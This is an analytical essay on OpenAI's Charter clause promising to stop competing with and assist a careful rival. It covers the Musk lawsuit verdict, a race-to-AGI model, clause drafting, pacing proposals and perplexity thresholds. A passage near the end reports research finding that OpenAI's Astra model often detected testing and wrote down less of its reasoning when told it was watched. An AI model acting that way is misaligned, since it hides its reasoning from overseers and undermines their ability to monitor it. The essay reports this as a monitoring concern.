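OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that they also said that no binding agreement required OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit and that it had needed billions of dollars for computing. In their closing argument, they told jurors that Musk was trying to attack a competitor, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

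The argument that donations came without conditions is stronger against Musk than against the public. In their April 2025 letter, the campaigners cited a California case holding that a charity must use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them. The charity's mission applies even if a donor attaches no special condition. But a donor who attached none will find it harder to show that the charity owed him something specific, such as keeping a certain corporate form.

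### What did the jury decide?

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict didn't bind the judge, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted it the same day.

The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), the first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had brought each claim too late. If the jurors answered yes, they were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself. They answered yes for both claims.

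IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for three counts. The third count probably concerned the allegation that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk had lost the right to sue over any alleged injuries that came before those dates, however strong his evidence.

The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its founding promises, and no court in the case has ruled on what the Charter requires. The verdict would also be a weak defence if OpenAI later refused to help a qualifying project, because time limits for suing generally run from the injury, or from when the plaintiff should have known about it, and the refusal would be a new event. Few people could sue over that refusal, however.

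### Has Musk appealed?

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Mondaq, he had not done so as of August 2026, and there is no known report of an appeal since.

The delay is procedural, since a losing party can normally appeal only once the whole case is over, and Musk's antitrust claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to use Rule 54(b), which lets a court enter a final judgment on some claims early if there is "no just reason for delay". She had not entered one by August.

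Some reports make the appeal sound further along than this. The Decoder says in its headline that Musk "appeals", but its article reports only that he announced he would. IBTimes Australia describes an appeal of the main verdict as under way, but the details it gives are of an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

If Musk appeals, he will probably struggle. The judge suggested this because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge also said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

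The advisory jury may give Musk an argument on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Federal rules require a judge who uses such a jury to find the facts herself. Gonzalez Rogers formally adopted the verdict on 20 May, but Musk's lawyers might argue that its two answers on a form give an appeals court too little to review.

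Even a successful appeal would only revive the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit status. A judge who eventually had to decide what OpenAI's charitable purpose was might consult the Charter and find the clause relevant. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said it wasn't clear whether the courts would ever get to "those substantive issues".

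### Why did the attorneys general get further?

Musk spent almost two years in federal court without getting a ruling on OpenAI's purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained a written commitment from OpenAI about the Charter by October 2025, though they never sued over the restructuring.

The attorneys general had the clearest authority to act because they supervise nonprofits. Musk seems to have recognised this, because he asked California to make him a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Attorney General Bonta's office refused in April 2025.

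The attorneys general also had better timing than Musk. He sued over things OpenAI had already done, so he had to prove that they were wrong and that he had sued in time. The attorneys general got involved while OpenAI still wanted them to promise not to object to its new structure, so they could ask for commitments about the future without proving any past breach. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the decision to keep the nonprofit in control had followed discussions with his office, Delaware's attorney general and civic leaders.

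Nor could OpenAI plausibly accuse the two states of trying to sabotage a competitor, as its lead lawyer said of Musk.

The best evidence that the Charter mattered in the negotiations is the Delaware official's remark that it was a key concession. The official was talking about the whole Charter, and there is no public evidence that either office bargained over the clause specifically. Not For Private Gain later connected the concession to the clause.

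The campaigners' letter asked OpenAI to keep the clause, and six months later the attorneys general required the company to publish the Charter, which contains it. The letter may have had some influence, but crediting it with the requirement would go too far, because officials reviewing OpenAI's mission would have read the Charter anyway.

### Musk's antitrust claims

Musk appears to be the only private litigant so far to have brought a broad antitrust challenge to the alliances among big technology companies, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). He and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. They argue that this could squeeze out competitors such as xAI.

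These claims are in tension with the clause, because Musk is asking a court to protect competition between AI developers, while the clause would have one of the largest developers stop competing and use its resources to help another. If OpenAI joined Anthropic under the clause, for instance, xAI would face a stronger leader and could object to that alliance much as it now objects to OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft.

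Someone could consistently hold both positions, wanting OpenAI to stop shutting out rivals and also to give way to a careful one. Exclusive deals like OpenAI's earlier one with Microsoft can even make the clause harder to carry out. But if Musk won on a broad theory about alliances between AI companies, OpenAI's lawyers would have another reason to advise against assisting a rival.

Gonzalez Rogers has already expressed doubts about the antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. That rivalry makes it harder for Musk to show that OpenAI and Microsoft have suppressed competition, and it is also what worried OpenAI when it wrote the clause.

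The case may end without a ruling on any of this. On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute, including every claim without a final judgment. As of August, the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose were still among them. If the parties settle, Proctor will only have to tell the court that they did, and the terms could stay confidential.

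## Would a better-drafted clause make the race safer?

A laboratory that is about to build AGI has less reason to rush if it knows that its closest competitor will drop out. This is the basic case for promises like OpenAI's. Two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formalised a similar argument in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model helps to explain why a promise to yield could make AGI safer, and why a vague promise probably wouldn't.

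### How the race model works

Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

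How a team values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In an example with invented capabilities, Lab A is at 1.0, OpenAI at 0.9 and Lab B at 0.6, and all have an enmity of 0.5. Lab A leads OpenAI by 0.1, so Lab A's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

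Lab A would like to be safer, but OpenAI would then cut its own precautions and overtake. If Lab A chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.7, and OpenAI could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning this way would be worth about 0.2 to OpenAI, while letting Lab A win would be worth only 0.15 (a 30% chance of a success that OpenAI values at 0.5). When Lab A's safety level is 0.2, both options are worth 0.1 to OpenAI, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

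If OpenAI promises to drop out and Lab A believes it, Lab A's nearest remaining competitor is Lab B. Lab B is 0.4 behind, so Lab A can raise its safety to 0.8.

| Situation | Lab A's lead over its nearest competitor | Lab A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI competes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| OpenAI stops | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| OpenAI stops, and its help adds 0.1 to Lab A's capability | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
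| OpenAI stops, but Lab B's capability is 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 70% |

OpenAI benefits too, because Lab A's success is now much more likely. The outcome is worth 0.4 to OpenAI, up from 0.1. That is more than the 0.2 that winning the original race was worth to Lab A.

But this works only if Lab A trusts the promise. Once Lab A has raised its safety to 0.8, its score is 0.2, and OpenAI could come back and overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. That would be worth nearly 0.7 to OpenAI, compared with 0.4 for staying out. Lab A can work this out too, so if only good intentions keep OpenAI out of the race, Lab A has to keep its safety near 0.2 in case OpenAI returns. A clause that OpenAI alone interprets would therefore add almost no safety in the model, even if OpenAI intended to honour it.

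A promise could also help by lowering enmity. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to succeed. This amounts to claiming an enmity near zero towards a good rival. If its enmity towards Lab A really were 0.1, OpenAI would have no reason to overtake Lab A, no matter how careful Lab A was. But employees and investors who own most of a company's shares may be less willing to lose.

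### The cost of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities, including a team's knowledge of its own, makes the race more dangerous. This is a difficulty for the clause, which depends on someone knowing how close the rival is. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, with enmity set at 0.5.

| What each laboratory knows | Chance of disaster with four laboratories | With three |
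|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 68% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 61% | 53% |

Removing one laboratory makes the race safer in every row. But three laboratories that know everything about each other are slightly more dangerous than four that know nothing. So if OpenAI could carry out the clause only by making every laboratory's progress public, the race might become more dangerous overall.

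Complete ignorance isn't a realistic starting point, since laboratories can already try each other's products. Still, the result is another reason to have a confidential intermediary examine the evidence.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety because it has no other use for the time, whereas a real company could release its AGI early or work on winning customers. The model also leaves out investors, governments and second chances. It still shows that dropping out does little good unless the leader believes the promise.

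### Couldn't OpenAI always call its rival unsafe?

OpenAI could object that a rival isn't safe enough to qualify, and it might be sincere. Anthropic is the developer that best fits the clause, yet thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its competitors "still woefully inadequate". An OpenAI director who wanted to keep competing could cite real criticism like this.

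The best reply is to write the tests before anyone knows which laboratory they will favour, and to have someone other than OpenAI apply them. A clause could require, for example, that the rival let outside evaluators examine its training, disclose serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and give its safety staff the power to delay a release. OpenAI couldn't then reject a rival that met all three just because OpenAI's directors distrusted it.

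Tests like these can still miss what matters most, such as whether managers will listen to bad news. It is also already late to write them fairly, because everyone at OpenAI can guess which rivals might be ahead in 2027. Any test OpenAI wrote now would look like a judgment of Anthropic or Google.

### Does a one-sided promise reward the wrong laboratory?

If OpenAI promises to yield and Lab B promises nothing, Lab B gets any safety benefit of OpenAI's withdrawal without giving anything up. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down first because every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and staff.

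In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. But in 2025, as Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The obvious answer is a reciprocal promise, under which OpenAI would yield only to laboratories that had promised to yield to it. In the example above, suppose OpenAI and Lab A don't yet know which will be slightly ahead. Without a promise, the winner gets 0.2 and the loser 0.1, an average of 0.15. With a promise that both trust, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser 0.4, an average of 0.6. Both should want to sign, at least until one becomes confident of winning.

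Developers have already made offers that depend on what others do. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". The company gives up nothing unless the others act, so its pledge doesn't reward a laboratory that refuses to take part. But the pledge achieves nothing if every laboratory waits for the rest. OpenAI's clause has an advantage here because OpenAI could at least begin to act alone.

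*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of when promises can work between two competitors. Under some conditions, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will carry on, and a reciprocal clause with a trusted judge could deal with that fear. Under others, both sides want to race, and no drafting would change that. In a third case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which Lab B might do once OpenAI had gone. Judging by the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. So Lab A and OpenAI might do well to show Lab B any alarming test results, even though Lab B has promised them nothing.

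### Would the winner become careless?

Competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in those practices. A project that had absorbed its closest competitor would have less reason to fear losing recruits, and one fewer strong laboratory would be testing its models and pointing out its mistakes.

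In the race model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer, because the leader loses everything in a disaster. This is too optimistic, since real companies don't bear all the harm from their accidents. Amodei's reply is more useful. He notes that a company that is behind can still push others to be safer, although with less force. Lab B and the rest of the industry would still compete with Lab A for staff.

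OpenAI could also keep up the pressure on Lab A by sending its own researchers there as inspectors with the right to publish what they found. They would be well-informed critics working inside the lab. The risk of carelessness is therefore a better reason to attach conditions to the help than to refuse it.

### Many companies or one winner?

OpenAI has now published its own argument against concentrating AI development. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI says that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. It also says that countries need capable systems for their security, and that everyone has an interest in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) being developed responsibly.

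OpenAI concludes that developers must go on competing while they agree on common safety standards. It wants an industry "in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race" with a sole winner. It proposes two principles for the standards:

- there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve;
- developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

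The first principle would apply even to AI that did exactly what its makers wanted, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The statement doesn't say who would enforce the limits. According to Mint, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

Altman had already raised this concern in September, when he named the concentration of power as one of two ways that AI could go catastrophically wrong, the other being loss of human control. According to Free Press Journal, he said that avoiding both meant not letting any single country or laboratory gain outsized power. In another essay after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy.

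The statement doesn't mention the stop-and-assist clause, and OpenAI could try to reconcile the two. If one of four leading laboratories dropped out, three would remain, and many companies could still sell AI products. But if the help worked as intended, Lab A would reach AGI well ahead of everyone else and would look a lot like the sole winner that OpenAI says it doesn't want.

OpenAI could limit Lab A's power by requiring it to license its AGI to competitors or to give an outside body a say in how the AGI was used. Even so, the objection about power is the hardest to answer with better drafting, because a larger lead gives Lab A both more time for safety and more power over everyone else. Someone who fears an accident more than a dictatorship should accept that trade, and someone who fears a dictatorship more should probably reject it.

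### What would a usable clause contain?

A usable clause would need at least eight terms that the Charter lacks. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Term | What it might require | Obstacle it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | A 60% chance that the rival builds AGI within two years, in two assessments three months apart | Nobody knows what "close" means, and forecasts jump around | The forecasts may be wrong |
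| Named, independent judge | A standing panel that can open an inquiry without OpenAI's permission | OpenAI's leaders would be judging their own company | Somebody has to choose and pay the panel |
| Access to the rival's evidence | A rival can qualify only if it has let the panel in | OpenAI can't see unreleased work | The rival can refuse |
| Graded duties | Small steps at a 30% chance, the full duty at 60% | The choice is all or nothing | The early steps may save little time |
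| Advance consents | Investors, lenders and suppliers accept the clause when they sign their contracts | They could sue, vote against a merger or call in loans | OpenAI still has to pay its bills |
| Competition clearance | Officials review a draft agreement before any rival qualifies | Agreeing to stop may be illegal | Officials may refuse or change their minds |
| Duty to report | A yearly statement of what OpenAI has checked and prepared | Nobody has to ask the question | OpenAI could publish a bland report |
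| Exit | OpenAI may resume if the panel finds that the rival has broken its conditions | Help could be irreversible | OpenAI may be too far behind to matter |

The trigger would have to take account of the third laboratory, Lab B, as well as the rival. The Charter's condition concerns only the rival and OpenAI, but OpenAI's departure helps little if Lab B is close behind. A better trigger would require the panel to find that OpenAI's departure would give the rival at least, say, four extra months. It should also apply when the rival and OpenAI are level, because they have the most reason to cut corners then.

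The panel would need to estimate the rival's odds of success as if the clause didn't exist. Otherwise the estimate would depend on the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI's help would make the rival more likely to succeed, so a forecaster who expected that help would raise her estimate before the panel had decided to give it.

To make the judge independent, the drafters could borrow from a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed in September 2026. The signers wanted evaluators that frontier developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those developers, and that receive no reward that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Funding such evaluators is a problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years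 in their evaluation partnership, with Anthropic funding Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, and a panel for the clause should be funded that way from the start.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful precedent for access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

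Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. A panel for the clause could restrict access to its material in a similar way. It would mostly need to know what a model can do, what training is planned and how well the safeguards work, so it could often manage without the architecture. But OpenAI's clause can't oblige a rival to let the panel in. OpenAI can only make access a condition of its help, and a confident front-runner might not want the help enough to agree.

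Duties that increase with the rival's chance of success would save time as well as reduce risk. At 30%, OpenAI and the rival would test each other's models and negotiate the terms of a handover. At 45%, OpenAI would no longer start training runs larger than its last one. It would end frontier training and lend the rival staff, then computing capacity, only after the chance had stayed at 60% or higher for three months. Starting at 30% would avoid the delay and weak bargaining position in the earlier handover scenario. A merger shouldn't be automatic at any level.

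OpenAI would have to get consent from investors and suppliers when it makes its deals with them. An investor who buys shares under a certificate that contains the clause would have little basis to complain when the company follows it, and a cloud supplier could agree from the start that OpenAI may pass its capacity to a qualifying project. In return, investors would pay less for the shares, or suppliers would charge more for the computers. Consent wouldn't stop a bankruptcy court from recovering gifts that OpenAI couldn't afford, so the clause would also need to require OpenAI to keep enough income to pay its debts.

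Because of competition law, the drafters should separate what OpenAI can do alone from what needs an agreement. If officials refused clearance for the joint parts, OpenAI would still have to end its frontier training, and only the assistance would lapse. Without that separation, OpenAI could treat a refusal as releasing it from the whole promise.

The duty to report is the easiest term to adopt, and OpenAI could do so immediately. A report could state when the panel last assessed a rival, whether anyone had negotiated model terms, and what the directors would do if the clause were triggered. It shouldn't disclose how close each laboratory is to AGI, given what the race model implies about information. OpenAI could still comply in form only. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a developer would find hard to game, and the same problem applies to a report on the clause.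 It would help if the panel could publicly contradict OpenAI's report.

The exit is the most delicate of the eight because it can make the promise less credible. Lab A will use its lead for safety only if it expects OpenAI to stay out, so OpenAI mustn't be free to return whenever it regrets its decision. The panel should decide whether the rival has broken its conditions, and OpenAI should have to give notice before it resumes competing. But a long notice period gives the rival time to finish. Ninety days might be reasonable a year before AGI but useless a month before, so the notice period would have to get shorter as AGI approached.

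Such a clause would make the promise much more believable than the Charter does. It would also be much harder to get OpenAI to sign, since the present clause is easy to keep on the website partly because it is vague.

### What does "pacing" ask instead?

Most of the cooperation that AI companies discussed in 2026 would have every laboratory slow down a little and none leave the race. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think the government should prepare the option now, choosing policies that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. The same reasoning supports drafting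 a usable clause early, because most of its terms impose little burden until the trigger is met.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned the idea into three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment, and he made clear that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

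In November, Amodei outlined a law to go with this. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of frontier AI in general. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Pacing is much more demanding for the leading laboratory than the stop-and-assist clause, under which it gives up nothing and receives help. With pacing, the leader has to slow down while it is winning and let outsiders check that it has. It also has to start now, whereas the clause lets OpenAI compete as hard as it likes until a rival meets the Charter's condition.

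In the race model, a shared limit can work as well as a withdrawal. Suppose Lab A and OpenAI both had to maintain a safety level of at least 0.8. Lab A would still win, with the same 20% chance of disaster as when OpenAI dropped out, and OpenAI could stay in business. Lab B, at 0.6, wouldn't need to join, because it would gain nothing by overtaking. But if Lab B were at 0.85, it could win by ignoring the limit. A shared limit therefore has to cover every laboratory near the front, while OpenAI can withdraw without anyone else's agreement.

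Both approaches depend on verification, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself is especially hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei puts the evaluators first because they could check from the inside, although thezvi complains that laboratories have so far given them less access than employees have.

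The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation that covers all American frontier developers, since it would bind those that wouldn't cooperate voluntarily. The article objects that heavy regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. Pacing could therefore also concentrate power, though in a few companies rather than the single one that stop-and-assist could leave in charge.

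The heads of the laboratories also disagree about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. Any of these bodies could also appoint a panel for the clause, which would be better than letting OpenAI choose its own judges.

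### Could perplexity be the common measure?

Shared limits need a measure of capability that works for every laboratory. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In a statement eight days later, OpenAI endorsed using it alongside other evaluations.

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69.

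Pachocki reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured mainly on OpenAI's own code. When OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models much better.

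Monitoring would be a good first test. According to Rodriguez, researchers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A binding threshold might have prevented the release.

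Perplexity has serious limitations, several of which Pachocki admits. Laboratories use different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The measure also ignores improvements made after a model's initial training, such as learning to reason step by step. Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and could do far more. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near it could hide large gains in ability.

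The proposal is also incomplete. Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes, and gave only an example of the monitoring progress he wanted. He also didn't say who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

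Perplexity would be useful but insufficient as a trigger for stop-and-assist. An independent panel could run OpenAI's and a rival's models on the same secret text, adjust for the different ways they divide it into tokens, and see whose initial training had gone further. That would be better than comparing public rankings of released models. But it wouldn't show how close either laboratory was to the Charter's AGI, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can do most economically valuable work. The panel would still need tests of real work and a forecast.

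The table compares what each approach asks of a laboratory.

| | Stop-and-assist | Embedded evaluators | Shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Only when a qualifying rival is close to AGI | All the time | Whenever a model approaches a limit |
| Does the laboratory keep building AGI? | No | Yes | Yes, after showing that its safeguards are adequate |
| What does it give a rival? | Staff, computing capacity or other help | Nothing | Comparable measurements of its progress |
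| Must its own work be safe? | The promise doesn't address this | Outsiders check | Yes, at each threshold |
| Who else must agree? | Nobody for stopping, the rival for assisting | The evaluators | Every laboratory near the front |

Of the three, only OpenAI's clause would require a laboratory to accept losing the race. The other two call for openness and restraint from laboratories that still expect to win, so those laboratories' leaders can endorse them more comfortably.

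The approaches could also support each other. Embedded evaluators could gather much of the evidence that a panel would need, and the panel could use shared thresholds to decide when to start investigating. If developers then failed to agree on a limit, or one of them broke it, the others could fall back on a stop-and-assist clause. They could stop competing among themselves and put their resources behind the most careful project, if it was far enough ahead for the extra help to give it more time. They would have to settle this in advance, because a laboratory that had just lost its lead would not want to negotiate.
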